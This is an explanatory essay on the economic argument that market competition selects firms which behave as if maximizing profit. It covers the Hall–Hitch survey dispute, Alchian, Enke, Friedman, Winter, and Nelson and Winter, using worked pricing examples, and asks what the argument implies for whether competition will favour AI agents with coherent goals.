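# Market selection arguments that firms behave as if maximizing profit, and what they imply for AI agents

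## Why economists assume that firms maximize profit, and why the question arises for AI

The theory of the firm is the branch of economics that studies how businesses decide what to make, how much to make, and what to charge. Its standard assumption is that firms maximize profit, meaning that each firm chooses the available action with the highest profit or, where the results are uncertain, the highest expected profit (the average of the possible profits, weighted by probability). Economists use this assumption to work out how prices, output and employment will respond to a rise in wages or a fall in demand, usually without examining how any particular firm makes decisions.

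Economists assume that firms maximize profit, though few think that every manager calculates how to do so. One defence of the assumption is the market selection argument that competition removes the firms that do not maximize profit, so the survivors behave as maximizers whether or not anyone in them tries to. Some writers on AI now make a similar argument about AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. They expect commercial competition to favour agents with coherent goals even if nobody designs them that way.

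### What a profit-maximizing firm does

Suppose a workshop makes chairs. It pays £300 a week in rent and other fixed costs, plus £10 in wood and labour for each chair. At a price of £50 it sells none, and it sells one more chair a week for every pound it takes off the price.

| Chairs a week | Price | Revenue | Total cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £40 | £400 | £400 | £0 |
| 15 | £35 | £525 | £450 | £75 |
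| 20 | £30 | £600 | £500 | £100 |
| 25 | £25 | £625 | £550 | £75 |
| 30 | £20 | £600 | £600 | £0 |

Profit peaks at 20 chairs. To sell the twentieth, the workshop must lower the price of every chair from £31 to £30, so its revenue rises by only £11, from £589 to £600. Economists call this extra £11 the marginal revenue. The chair adds £10 to costs, which is its marginal cost. A twenty-first chair would bring in £9 and still cost £10. The workshop therefore expands until marginal revenue has fallen to marginal cost. Economists call this way of reasoning marginal analysis or marginalism. In a perfectly competitive market, where there are so many sellers that none of them can move the price, marginal revenue equals the price. The rent affects whether the workshop is worth running at all, but not how many chairs it should make.

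To follow this rule on purpose, the owner has to know how many chairs would sell at prices the workshop has never charged.

### The survey dispute, 1939 to 1946

In the 1930s a group of Oxford economists asked businessmen how they set prices, and R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch published the answers in 1939. They looked especially for signs that businessmen estimated the elasticity of demand (how strongly sales react to a change in price) and tried to equate marginal revenue with marginal cost, as the marginal rule requires. They found little evidence of either. "Most of our informants were vague about anything so precise as elasticity", they wrote (reprinted in the blog post *Hall and Hitch on Marginal Cost and Price*, 2013), and many of the businessmen made no estimate of marginal cost.

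The businessmen described a rule of thumb that Hall and Hitch named "full cost". The firm takes the direct cost of a unit, adds a percentage to cover overheads at some assumed level of output, and then adds a conventional profit, often 10 per cent. According to *フル・コスト・プリンシプル研究（2）*, a Japanese translation of their paper by 宮坂 (Miyasaka), 30 of the 38 firms held to full cost: 12 always, 15 in normal times, and 3 (all in textiles) in principle, though a long depression in their trade had kept them from practising it. Only two of the 30 would charge more when they had more orders than they could easily fill. The sample was small and lopsided, with 33 manufacturers, and Hall and Hitch had reached the firms through personal introductions. They warned against reading much into the percentages, and thought their businessmen were probably more efficient and reflective than average. If they were,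 the bias makes the finding harder to reconcile with marginalism, since these were the people most likely to be doing marginal calculations.

Suppose the owner of the chair workshop regards 30 chairs a week as normal output. The rent then comes to £10 a chair and the full cost to £20, and adding 10 per cent for profit gives a price of £22. At that price the workshop sells 28 chairs and makes £36 a week, when it could have made £100. Adding 50 per cent would have given the profit-maximizing price of £30, but the rule gives no reason to add 50 rather than 10. Heflebower (1955) wrote in *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices* that such a rule could maximize profits "only by accident, not by design".

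Hall and Hitch explained this behaviour by the uncertainty firms faced about their rivals. Most of their firms had a few close rivals and could not tell how these would react to a price change. A firm feared that if it raised its price, the others would keep theirs and take its customers, and that if it cut its price, the others would cut too and it would gain little. The firm's demand curve then has a kink at the current price, and over a wide range of costs the firm does best to leave the price unchanged. This accounted for why prices hardly moved in many industries in the 1930s while output fell. But Mongin (1997) points out in *The Marginalist Controversy* that the kink explains rigid prices only for a firm that maximizes profit and has some idea of its demand, whereas Hall and Hitch had justified full-cost pricing on the ground that producers cannot know their demand.

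Keynes remarked in the same year that most businessmen were surprised by the suggestion that marginal cost should govern their prices. According to the passage in *Hall and Hitch on Marginal Cost and Price*, they thought this policy would quickly bankrupt anyone who tried it. Their view of which firms survive competition was the opposite of the economists'.

The American dispute began over wages. Around 1940 a minimum wage raised labour costs in the American South relative to the North, yet employment in some of the affected industries then grew faster in the South. Lester (1946), in *Shortcomings of Marginal Analysis for Wage-Employment Problems*, took this as a reason to question the theory. He had asked companies by questionnaire what they did when their relative costs went up. By Mongin's account the most frequent answer was to raise efficiency, followed by installing labour-saving equipment,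 selling harder, and changing price or quality. Cutting output and employment, the adjustment that the competitive model predicts, came last. Lester also inferred that a firm that can find efficiencies once wages rise must have been passing up profit before.

Fritz Machlup replied in the same journal a few months later. He distrusted questionnaires because their samples were unrepresentative and the answers ambiguous. He also argued that the evidence counted only against the simplest model, short-run profit maximization under perfect competition, and that other marginalist models could accommodate it. Full-cost pricing, for example, might be a way for members of a cartel to keep their prices in line.

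Machlup is best remembered for an analogy with driving. A theorist explaining how drivers overtake lorries would write down the speeds of three vehicles, the distances between them and the acceleration available, and solve for the moment to pull out. A real driver just sizes up the situation, without calculating anything. Two decades later, in *Theories of the Firm*, Machlup (1967) added that people had overlooked half of what he meant. The model predicts that traffic as a whole will slow down in fog, not that any particular driver will, and it may fail altogether when there are only a few cars on the road. Mongin still finds the original defence weak. Machlup wanted economists to judge the theory by its predictions about the direction in which prices, output and employment change, and much of Lester's evidence, like that of Hall and Hitch, concerned exactly such changes.

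The profession nonetheless sided with marginalism, in America after a conference in 1953 at which Heflebower reviewed the evidence. He had some good material. Firms' margins rose and fell with the business cycle, and actual selling prices drifted away from the full-cost figure. General Motors computed an elaborate standard price for its cars and then generally charged less, because the price had to stand up against those of other makers. So demand did influence prices, through the back door. But that is a weaker finding than profit maximization, which for a firm with some control over its price implies a definite formula:

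(P − MC) / P = 1 / e

Here P is the price, MC the marginal cost and e the elasticity of demand. The chair workshop satisfies the formula at £30, where the elasticity is 1.5 and both sides equal two-thirds, but not at £22. Mongin complains that Heflebower did not test the formula, even roughly, and settled for showing that demand mattered in some way.

Machlup judged that the fight over marginalism "ended in a draw". Marginalism still dominated the textbooks, while journals kept publishing research on alternatives. But he noted that even proponents of the best-known alternatives expected to replace marginalism mainly in industries with few firms and weak competition. Hardly anyone disputed marginalism's results where competition was heavy.

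That concession matters because it shifts the theory's support from how businessmen think to the market they compete in. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) traces how the economist Armen Alchian made the same shift in 1950. Lester had argued that the theory was wrong because businessmen do not think in marginal terms, and Machlup that it was right because they do. Alchian later described the two positions as equally irrelevant. If competition decides which firms remain, surveys of how businessmen think cannot settle whether the theory is right.

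### Selection and the "as if" claim

Biologists and economists both use "selection" to mean a process with three ingredients. The first is variation, meaning that members of a population differ in some respect that matters. The second is heredity, meaning that the differences persist or pass to copies. The third is differential survival, meaning that some variants last longer or multiply faster because of these differences.

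Suppose a few hundred chair workshops each face the demand in the table and have a full cost of £20, to which each adds its own habitual percentage. The differences between these percentages are the variation. Heredity comes from owners keeping the same percentage from year to year and teaching it to whoever opens a new branch. A workshop that adds 120 per cent charges £44, sells six chairs, loses £96 a week and eventually closes. One that adds 50 per cent has £100 a week to put into another branch, so its habit spreads. The process stops if any ingredient is missing. If all the workshops added the same percentage, there would be no differences to select among, and if owners picked a new one at random every week, last week's profit would have no bearing on next week's price. The unit of selection, the thing that persists and spreads, is a pricing habit in this example, but it could also be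 a whole firm.

Suppose that after many years most of the remaining workshops charge £30. An economist could then say that they behave as if they were maximizing profit. An "as if" claim means that behaviour matches what a maximizer would do, but leaves open why. One owner may have worked out the demand curve, while another may charge £30 because the previous owner did.

The strength of an "as if" claim depends on the range of conditions it covers. If the cost of wood and labour rises from £10 to £14 a chair, the most profitable price becomes £32, at which the workshop sells 18 chairs. An owner who calculates will move to that price, while one who follows tradition will stay at £30, the price both charged before the change. The difference between them hardly matters for a claim about the price on a given day, but it matters a good deal for predicting what a change in costs will do, which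 is what economists mostly want from the theory.

### Coherence and goals in an AI agent

For an AI agent the corresponding idea is coherence: the degree to which its choices fit together as the pursuit of one stable set of goals. Take an agent that buys supplies for an office and compares suppliers two at a time. Offered A or B, it takes A. Offered B or C, it takes B. Offered C or A, it takes C. Each choice might pass without comment, but no ranking lies behind them. If there were one, every supplier would have a score u, the agent would always take the higher score, and

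u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)

would have to hold, which would make A's score higher than itself. In practice, what the office gets depends on the order of the comparisons. If the agent compares A with B and then the winner with C, it ends up with C. If it starts with B and C and then brings in A, it ends up with A.

An agent can change its choices and still be coherent. If it prefers supplier A on weekdays and supplier B at weekends because only B delivers on Saturdays, its preferences form a consistent ranking once the delivery day is part of the description. Its choices are incoherent if they change when nothing it is supposed to care about has changed, for example when only the order of the options or the wording of the request is different. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual standard of full coherence is the expected utility maximizer, an agent whose choices all fit one consistent set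 of preferences and probabilities. Coherence doesn't depend on what the agent's goals are, so an agent that always picks the most expensive supplier is coherent.

Goal-directedness is a different property. A system is goal-directed if it represents an outcome and selects its actions by whether they lead to it. For chess positions with only a few pieces left, programmers have compiled tables that list a best move for every position. A program that only looks up its moves in such a table plays perfectly, as if it wanted to win. Another program may search ahead, score the positions it could reach and pick the move with the best score. The two can play identical moves. But if the scoring is reversed, the searching program will choose moves that help it lose, while the program with the table will keep playing the winning moves.

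It is easy to confuse three claims about a firm or an AI agent: that it survives, that it behaves as if it had one goal, and that it has one goal inside it. To check survival, we can see, for example, whether the firm is still trading or a company still uses the agent. Checking the second claim requires observing many choices made under different conditions. Establishing the third requires evidence about what produces those choices, either from the mechanism itself or from behaviour in situations unlike any that have shaped the firm or agent.

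Any of these can hold without the others. The workshop that charges £22 survives on its £36 a week without behaving like a maximizer. The owner who charges £30 out of habit behaves like a maximizer as long as costs stay the same, but isn't trying to maximize profit. An owner who wants only profit but misjudges demand charges the wrong price.

Developers keep and copy some versions of their AI agents and drop others, and customers choose among the resulting products, so the three ingredients of selection are at least roughly in place. Will that competition leave mainly agents whose choices are consistent with pursuing one set of goals, even if nobody set out to build them that way? If so, will those agents have such goals inside them, or only behave as if they did?

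## The original argument by Alchian, Enke and Friedman

Between 1950 and 1953 Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman each argued that competition selects firms by their results, so economists can predict much about an industry without knowing how its businessmen think. Alchian claimed only that surviving firms do better than the rivals they actually face. Enke added that where competition is strong, firms that do better than their rivals come close to doing as well as possible. Friedman used the argument to defend the usual assumption that firms maximize profit, which Alchian had proposed to give up.

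### Why "maximize profit" is no guide to action

Levallois traces Alchian's interest in uncertainty to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation financed mainly by the US air force, where he worked as an economist from the late 1940s. RAND's early attempts to plan weapons systems convinced him that marginal analysis was impossible when costs and conditions were still unknown.

Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) starts from the problem that, when the future is uncertain, each action has a spread of possible outcomes, and the spreads of different actions overlap. Suppose the chair workshop can keep earning a safe £100 a week, or switch to a new design that will earn £300 a week if customers like it and lose £60 if they don't, with equal chances. The owner can tell which choice earned more only afterwards. Beforehand, the owner can compare only the two spreads,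 and Alchian, following the economist Gerhard Tintner, thought it made no sense to ask which of them is "the maximum". The owner can prefer one spread to the other, but that preference depends on an attitude to risk, which the instruction to maximize profit doesn't specify.

The usual answer is to take the higher average, which here is the new design at £120. Alchian objected that the average leaves out the spread, which is what makes the choice uncertain. The spread matters a great deal to a workshop with £50 in the bank, since one bad week would put it out of business. He also argued that better forecasts would not remove all uncertainty, because some problems have a definite best answer but too many variables for anyone to find it.

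### Survival by positive profits

Alchian argued that even if firms cannot maximize profit, those that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning or luck produced the result. This is a much weaker requirement than maximum profit. A firm only needs to do better than its actual competitors, just as a runner can win a race in which everybody is loafing. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits", he wrote. He expected that the more uncertain the world, the more often profits would go to the venturesome and lucky rather than to the careful.

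Alchian first assumed away all foresight to show how much selection could explain. In his example, thousands of travellers set out from Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. We might call them wise, but they were lucky. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the travellers stranded there can move again, and the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller has changed course. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without knowing anything about the travellers' reasons.

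Alchian used the term "adoption" for the survival of firms that happen to fit their environment. In adaptation, firms instead change themselves to fit. An observer who sees only the survivors will find it hard to tell the two apart.

His wage example is aimed at Lester's questionnaires. Suppose half the laundries in a city use ten workers and two machines, and the other half use six workers and six machines. A worker and a machine each cost £10 a day, so every laundry spends £120. If the wage rises to £15, the first kind of laundry spends £170 and the second £150. If a day's washing brings in £160, the laundries with ten workers lose money and close, and the industry goes from two workers per machine to one. Every owner could have truthfully told Lester that the higher wage had not changed how he ran his business. The prediction is about the mix of firms in the industry, which can change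 even if no firm changes its methods.

The obvious reply is that firms that last for generations must be doing something right. Alchian met it with a model from the French mathematician Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss has drawn level. Alchian reported that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand, with heirs taking over the game. The chance that a pair is still playing after N tosses is roughly

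√(2 / πN)

Ten years is about 105 million tosses. The chance that a pair is still playing after that many is about 1 in 13,000, so about 78 of the million pairs would remain. After a thousand years, about eight would remain. Alchian's figures were therefore a little high but of the right order of magnitude.

In each of these pairs, the same player has been ahead since the first toss, which looks like consistent success from outside. By the same formula, a game that has lasted a century has an even chance of reaching four centuries, while a game that has just begun will probably end within seconds. So age can predict survival even where there is no skill. Borel's model shows only that age alone is no evidence against luck, not that old firms survived by luck. Alchian said that to judge whether they did, one would have to know how many firms started out and how large, risky and frequent their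 bets were.

### Imitation and trial and error

Alchian believed that businessmen act with purpose, so after showing what adoption by the environment could do by itself, he added purposeful behavior to his argument in two forms.

In Alchian's account, a firm that cannot calculate the best action can still imitate the common features of successful firms. Alchian thought that conventional mark-ups, standard accounting ratios and the habit of following a competitor's prices all arose this way. The full-cost rule that Hall and Hitch had struggled to reconcile with theory would then summarize what had once worked for some firm. Firms often copy inaccurately, and the result is sometimes an improvement, so they can innovate without meaning to. Alchian ended with an analogy to biology, in which imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

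Market selection resembles natural selection only loosely. An animal gets its genes from its parents, while a firm can copy a pricing rule from an unrelated firm at any time. A rule may therefore spread through an industry even if no firm ever closes. Imitators also don't know which of a successful firm's habits made it successful, so they may copy useless ones too.

The other form of purposeful behaviour is trial and error, in which a firm tries something, keeps it if results improve, and repeats. Alchian named two conditions for this to lead to maximum profit, as many economists supposed it would. The firm must be able to tell whether a trial has succeeded, and profit must rise at every step on the way to the best position. He compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. By always crawling upwards, it will reach the top of the rock it is on, but it might have to climb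 down first to reach the top of the mound. An owner who starts at £22 a chair and raises the price a pound at a time will see profit rise until he reaches £30. But he won't find out that way whether a factory, which might lose money for its first two years, would have earned ten times as much.

When conditions keep changing, a firm may not reach even a local optimum by trial and error. If profit goes up in the week after a price rise, the owner can't tell whether the price or a change in demand was responsible. He learns for certain only whether the business can carry on. Alchian thought the evidence was overwhelmingly against economic life meeting both conditions needed for trial and error to find the optimum, though he cited none.

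How likely somebody is to try a business practice is a separate question from how likely the practice is to survive once tried. Alchian's theory deals with the second question. He saw no reason to suppose that the practices most likely to survive are also the most likely to be tried.

### Penrose's objection to biological analogies

Edith Penrose attacked Alchian's theory in 1952, along with two biological analogies by the economist Kenneth Boulding. As Levallois recounts in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she accepted analogies that merely enliven an explanation, but held that an analogy meant to do the explaining needs some reason to believe that the two processes are alike. She thought the likeness failed here because firms do what they do through people's decisions, mostly made in search of profit, and the biological account has no place for decisions. A contributor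 to the online discussion forum Liberty Matters (2017) similarly argues that before a profitable practice can spread through a market, some entrepreneur has to notice an opportunity that others have missed.

Gojon (2023), in a student paper, reports another of her objections, that if economists could know which firms were going to survive, they would know how to make a profit. This objection applies better to the travellers than to the laundries. Someone who knows which road has petrol could sell the information. To make the laundry prediction, an economist only needs to know that a higher wage hurts firms with many workers more than firms with few. But laundry owners know that too, and some of them will buy machines before they are forced to, so in practice adaptation will be mixed up with adoption from the start.

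Penrose also worried that describing the growth of firms as a natural process makes it seem inevitable and draws attention away from human decisions and public policy. Levallois thinks later commentators have consistently ignored this political concern. Penrose cited a remark, attributed to John D. Rockefeller, that compared the growth of a large business to breeding a perfect rose by sacrificing the early buds around it. Her concern is about how people might use the theory, which could still be true.

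Alchian answered in 1953 that his theory did not depend on the biology, which he had added because readers of an earlier draft thought it would help. Penrose replied by quoting Alchian's own claim to have embodied the principles of biological evolution. Alchian gave her some support three decades later, when he told a conference that he had simply applied "the well-known evolutionary theory". Levallois mostly agrees with Alchian's 1953 answer and reads the argument as basically statistical. In a footnote, Alchian compared it to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that predicts how a gas behaves without following each molecule. The examples of the travellers and the laundries support this reading, since neither needs any biology.

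Penrose's main charge was too broad, because Alchian had devoted a section of his paper to purposeful imitation and innovation. He held that foresight can produce the predicted pattern but isn't necessary for it. Her objection does apply to the question he left open, which is what practices people will think of trying. In her own theory of the firm, a few years later, growth depended on the businessman's search for profit. Late in life she told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had changed her mind about evolutionary explanations and no longer took human deliberation for granted.

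### Enke: strong competition narrows the gap

Enke, the colleague who had urged Alchian to write up what began as remarks to a class, published his own version in 1951, which Blume and Easley (2007) quote in *Market Competition and Selection*. He argued that in the long run, active competition tends to leave only firms that have "almost or completely" optimized their position, through great skill or good luck. He concluded that economists can then predict the group's behaviour as if each firm knew how to earn the most.

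Suppose that farms grow wheat by three methods, which cost £100, £110 and £130 a tonne, including the normal profit an owner needs to stay in business. At a price of £120, farms using the most expensive method lose money and the others do well. The farms that produce at £100 make the most, so they can expand the most, and newcomers copy them. As they grow, more wheat reaches the market and the price falls. Below £110 the middle group loses money too, and the price keeps falling until it reaches £100. At £120 a farm could survive by being more efficient than some of its rivals, but at £100 only farms using the best method can cover their costs.

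The price falls only because farms sell the same thing to the same buyers. Enke explicitly excluded industries made up of isolated monopolies. The chair workshop is such a monopoly because nobody else can sell to its customers, so nothing forces the owner to give up the £22 price.

The example also assumes that some farm has already found the £100 method. If the cheapest method anyone has tried costs £110, the price stops falling there, and the surviving farms use the best method tried rather than the best possible. Blume and Easley make the same point about both Enke and Friedman, arguing that competition cannot select a profit-maximizing firm if there isn't one. Alchian had dismissed the claim that perfect competition closes the gap between positive and maximum profit as resting on "a very implausible assumption". Enke's version doesn't need perfect competition, but it does need some firm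 to find the optimum, which Alchian would not grant in general.

### Friedman: selection as a licence to assume maximization

Friedman took up the argument in a 1953 essay on method. He thought most of the articles in the dispute between Lester and Machlup had missed the main issue, which was whether the theory's predictions came true. He considered businessmen's accounts of their own reasoning irrelevant.

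One of Friedman's examples is the leaves on a tree. We can predict where they will be thickest by supposing that each leaf tries to get as much sunlight as it can, knows the relevant physics, and can move to any free position. Leaves do none of this, but the prediction is mostly right because they grow better where there is more sun. Another example is the expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict by supposing that he works out the angles with complicated formulas. If asked, he will say that he just figures it out. Friedman argued that a businessman's claim to price at average cost is about as helpful as the billiard player's answer, and does not test the theory.

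We have more reason to expect near-perfect choices from the expert billiard player than from a surviving firm. We call the player an expert, and nobody earns that name without making difficult shots, but a firm can stay open without showing comparable skill. By Alchian's standard, a surviving firm is like a player who has so far beaten the other members of his club, so how well it must be run to survive depends on how good its competitors are.

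Friedman used selection to close this gap. A firm may decide by habit or by chance, but if its behavior happens to be consistent with maximizing returns, it will prosper and gain the resources to expand. Otherwise it will tend to lose resources, and can survive only if outsiders keep adding more. The maximization hypothesis therefore "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival". The exception for outside resources is broad, since it covers firms with patient investors, rich parent companies or government support. Friedman did not estimate how common such firms are.

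Friedman addressed Alchian's point about uncertainty in a footnote. He agreed that nobody can deliberately maximize profit in advance, and defined the "expected returns" that firms maximize broadly enough to cover several ways of ranking risky prospects. Under that definition, a workshop that adopts a new chair design for its higher average return and one that rejects it for safety can both count as maximizers. Which of them competition favours depends on how each fares over time, a question Friedman set aside.

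Written out in steps, with Alchian's position on each, the argument runs as follows.

1. *Firms behave in different ways, and some behave as a maximizer would.* Alchian rejects this as a general assumption. With enough variety somebody may hit on the best action, much as one of a large enough crowd betting at random will pick the winner of all eight races. But competition can choose only among actions that firms have actually tried.
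2. *Firms that behave as a maximizer would prosper and expand.* Alchian rejects this as a rule. A well-chosen action can turn out badly, and a reckless one can make a fortune.
3. *Firms that behave otherwise lose resources and disappear, unless outsiders support them.* Alchian rejects this most firmly. A firm that falls short of the maximum still makes a profit if it is better than its rivals.
4. *Conditions and firms' habits both last long enough for growth and failure to change the industry.* Friedman takes this for granted. Alchian makes lasting conditions an explicit proviso, and the economist Sidney Winter later questioned whether habits last.
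5. *The firms that remain therefore behave as if they maximized profit.* Alchian rejects this. He allows that selection may push the survivors in that direction.
6. *Economists can therefore assume maximization when they predict the effects of a change.* Alchian accepts that the marginal tools will show which kinds of firm a change favours. He does not accept that firms will end up at the optimum.

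Alchian anticipated this use of his argument. In a footnote he wrote that readers could, if they preferred, take it as a reason why the ordinary model predicts well even though nobody can maximize, but he reminded them of the dangers. *Allusions to Evolution* (Vromen 2011) contrasts Alchian, who warned economists not to let selection make them overconfident, with Friedman, who saw no cause for concern. Later Chicago economists such as Gary Becker and Gordon Tullock treated Friedman's argument as settled and applied it to biology. According to Blume and Easley, Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that economists who rely on selection should model the process itself.

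Scholars still dispute how much weight Friedman put on selection. He wrote that the theory's long record of use without being contradicted was more important evidence than selection, though he admitted that this evidence was scattered and very hard to document. Vromen (2014), in *Competition as an evolutionary process*, disagrees with the historian of economics Mark Blaug about how much selection mattered to Friedman's argument. But both agree that if Friedman was describing anything real about firms, it was selection, not a profit motive that overrides all others.

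The difference between Alchian and Friedman matters most for prediction. Alchian warned that confidence in the predicted effect of a tax or a minimum wage should depend on how close firms were to the optimum beforehand. When wood and labour go up by £4 a chair, a workshop that maximizes profit makes two fewer chairs a week. A workshop that adds 10 per cent to full cost raises its price from £22 to £26.40, sells about four fewer, and starts making a small loss. The standard theory predicts the right direction for both workshops, but less than half of the fall in output for the second. That workshop had survived for years on its pricing rule, but now it has to change the rule, find money elsewhere, or close.

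## Winter's objections and the evolutionary theory of the firm

Friedman described selection in a few sentences, without a model of how it works. The American economist Sidney Winter supplied one in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). He showed that competition produces Friedman's result only under strict conditions, and that surviving firms may still respond to a change quite differently from a profit maximizer. In his encyclopedia entry *Competition and Selection* (1987), Winter called the selection claim a "crutch" for standard theory. In the revised entry (2008), he added that the claim holds as a theorem in some explicit models, but that these models show how strong its assumptions must be.

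### Rules and actions

Penrose had also objected that competition cannot weed out bad firms if firms behave at random. According to Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, this criticism strongly influenced Winter. Winter separated a firm's actions, such as the price it charges this week, from its rules of action, such as how it sets its price. A firm's profit depends on its actions, but only its rules last long enough to spread.

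In Winter's model, each firm keeps its own rule. Firms that make a profit reinvest it and grow, firms that make losses shrink, and firms that break even stay the same size. Breaking even includes the normal return that keeps an owner in business. The process stops when every remaining firm breaks even, which Winter called a selection equilibrium. Firms with non-maximizing rules can survive in it if their rules happen to produce the profit-maximizing action at the equilibrium price.

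Suppose a wheat farm has fixed costs of £2,500, and its other costs in pounds equal the square of its output in tonnes. Fifty tonnes then cost £5,000, or £100 a tonne, and any other output costs more per tonne. Consider three farmers:

- Anna works out the most profitable output at each price, which is half a tonne for every pound in the price.
- Ben always grows 50 tonnes.
- Carl subtracts 50 from the price in pounds and grows that many tonnes.

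At £100 a tonne, all three grow 50 tonnes and break even, so competition does not drive out Ben or Carl. If demand rises and the price goes to £120, Anna grows 60 tonnes, Ben still grows 50 and Carl grows 70. Anna then makes £1,100 and the others make £1,000 each.

An economist who assumed that all three farmers were maximizers would have been right about their output at £100. But they would also predict that a price rise to £120 increases output by 20 per cent, when the increase could be anything from nothing to 40 per cent, depending on how many farmers are like Ben and how many are like Carl. More time at £100 would not have removed the non-maximizers, because the three farms are equally profitable at that price.

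### What selection needs

Friedman's conclusion requires that firms keep their rules, copy them accurately when they expand, and earn their profits mainly from those rules rather than from luck. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal special issue, describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's performance depends on skill and chance. If good luck tends to persist from year to year and occasionally comes in very large amounts, the best results increasingly go to lucky firms, and selection can work against the most skilled ones.

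As Blume and Easley noted, competition can spread the best rule only if some firm finds it. Firms may not find it if they satisfice, Herbert Simon's term for searching for something better only when results fall below an acceptable level. The workshop that charges £22 a chair and makes £36 a week may be content with that and never find out that it could make £100. Winter's *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (1971) combined satisficing with selection in a model of a competitive industry. As the title suggests, the supply of better rules may depend on the few firms that innovate.

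Schwesinger (2013), in *Natural and Economic Selection*, argues that economists who invoke natural selection overrate what it can do in nature. New variants mostly rearrange genes that species have shared for hundreds of millions of years, and no new body plan has appeared since the Cambrian period, so natural selection works on a range of possibilities that history has already narrowed. Schwesinger thinks something similar applies to people in business, whose sense of fairness and limited ability to calculate restrict the behaviour that markets can select from. Firms may still find the best rule, but economists can't assume that they do.

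Friedman wrote that a successful business acquires the resources to expand. But it expands only if its owner uses them for that purpose. An owner who makes £100 a week and reinvests a third of it will grow more slowly than one who makes £36 and reinvests everything. Large organizations may also survive because of their size. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reports Barnett's argument that institutional advantages protect large organizations from failure even when they compete poorly, and his finding that large survivors put less competitive pressure on their rivals.

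A firm with market power can even become more likely to survive by giving up some profit, as Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* Suppose two workshops sell to the same customers and make £100 each. If one cuts its price so far that its own profit falls to £60 and its rival's to £40, it earns less than before but more than its rival. So Friedman's conclusion requires that the most profitable firms grow fastest and that firms are too small to reduce one another's profits.

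Even when all this holds, selection may take a long time. Suppose maximizers make up a tenth of an industry and grow by 5 per cent a year, while the other firms grow by 3 per cent. The maximizers will need about 230 years to reach nine-tenths of the industry, or about 40 years if they grow by 15 per cent a year. In models that Carroll and Harrison based on a large body of research on competition among organizations, industries took a very long time to settle, and weaker strategies often survived if they had gained a large enough foothold early. Friedman's argument therefore requires differences in growth that are large compared with the speed at which tastes, technology and costs change.

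Finally, making good decisions costs money. Suppose the owner of one chair workshop pays £20 a week for market research, which confirms that £30 is the best price. Another owner charges £30 because her father did. She has £100 a week to expand with, and he has £80. When wood and labour rise to £14 a chair, the best price becomes £32. He switches to it and makes £24 a week before paying for the research. She stays at £30 and makes £20, so his £20 of research has gained him only £4.

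Winter anticipated the reply that profit should include the cost of deciding, which would make the daughter the better maximizer. To know which decisions are worth reviewing, a firm needs information about whether conditions have changed, and getting it also costs money. The firm would have to decide how much to spend on this information, which raises the same problem again. Friedman's conclusion is safest where calculation costs little compared with what it earns, or where firms have already acquired good habits without calculating.

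### A mark-up that stops fitting

Hall and Hitch's businessmen added a fixed percentage to their costs, and such a rule can match a maximizer's behaviour more closely than the chair examples suggest. Suppose a workshop makes stools at a marginal cost of £10 each, and the elasticity of demand is 3 at every price. The formula (P − MC) / P = 1 / e then gives

P = MC × e / (e − 1) = £10 × 3/2 = £15

so the best price is always marginal cost plus 50 per cent. A workshop that has always added 50 per cent will charge exactly what a maximizer would. It will also respond correctly when its costs change. The table compares the rule with the best price, assuming that the workshop initially sells 80 stools a week at £15 and, when the elasticity changes, still sells 80 at that price.

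| Elasticity | Marginal cost | Price under the rule | Weekly profit before rent | Best price | Weekly profit before rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £10 | £15 | £400 | £15 | £400 |
| 3 | £12 | £18 | £278 | £18 | £278 |
| 2 | £10 | £15 | £400 | £20 | £450 |
| 5 | £10 | £15 | £400 | £12.50 | £498 |

An economist could watch this workshop through many changes in the price of wood and never see it depart from profit maximization. But if a new competitor opens nearby and the price elasticity of demand rises to 5, the workshop still charges £15 and gives up about a fifth of the profit it could have made. If its rent is £250 a week, it can stay open in every case in the table.

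A long record of successful "as if" predictions therefore supports the assumption only for the kinds of change the record contains. Friedman's own examples would respond differently to unfamiliar changes, because the leaves, the billiard player and the firm each behave well for a different reason. *A Tale of Two Classics* identifies these reasons as genetic evolution, individual learning and cultural evolution, respectively. On a table with an unfamiliar slope, the billiard player would miss at first and then improve with practice, but a leaf would not learn anything new however long it was in the shade.

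Selection does start again after every change, as a defender of Friedman can say, but the variety it needs may be gone. If competition has spent decades closing workshops that didn't add 50 per cent, few will be left that add 25. Owners who paid for market research may have gone too, since in all those years they learned from it only what their rivals were already doing. Selection works best when conditions stay the same for a long time, but that stability can leave an industry badly prepared for change. Economists also usually want to know what effect a tax or a new competitor will have in the next few years, before selection has had time to do much.

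### Routines and search

In 1982 Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter published *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, an alternative to the standard theory of the firm. They started from an example close to Machlup's driver, who overtakes a lorry without calculating anything. They agreed that he is skilled, but objected to treating skill as maximization. Calling a driver skilled compares him with other drivers, whereas saying that he maximizes means that nobody could do better with what was available to him, which we can't judge without knowing what that was. A skill is also suited to the conditions in which someone acquired it, so an American driver in England may try to avoid oncoming traffic by steering to the right.

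A routine is to a firm what a skill is to a person. It is a regular way of doing things that persists and can be copied. Much of the knowledge in a routine is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to explain it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, from whom Nelson and Winter took the idea, gave the example of swimmers, who stay afloat by keeping more air in their lungs than usual, generally without knowing that they do. Similarly, an assembly-line worker knows what to do when a half-finished car arrives, without being told. Nelson and Winter wrote that organizations "remember by doing". A firm whose lathe operators have stopped making a certain part will gradually lose the ability to make it, even if it keeps the drawings.

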